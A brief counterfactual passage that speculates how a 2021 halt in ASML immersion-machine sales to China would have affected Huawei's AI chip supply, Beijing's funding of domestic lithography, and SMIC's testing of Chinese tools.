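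If ASML had stopped selling immersion machines to China in 2021, Huawei would have far fewer AI chips today, but Beijing would almost certainly have financed the lithography projects anyway. SMIC might also have begun testing Chinese machines well before 2025, because it could not have bought better ones.
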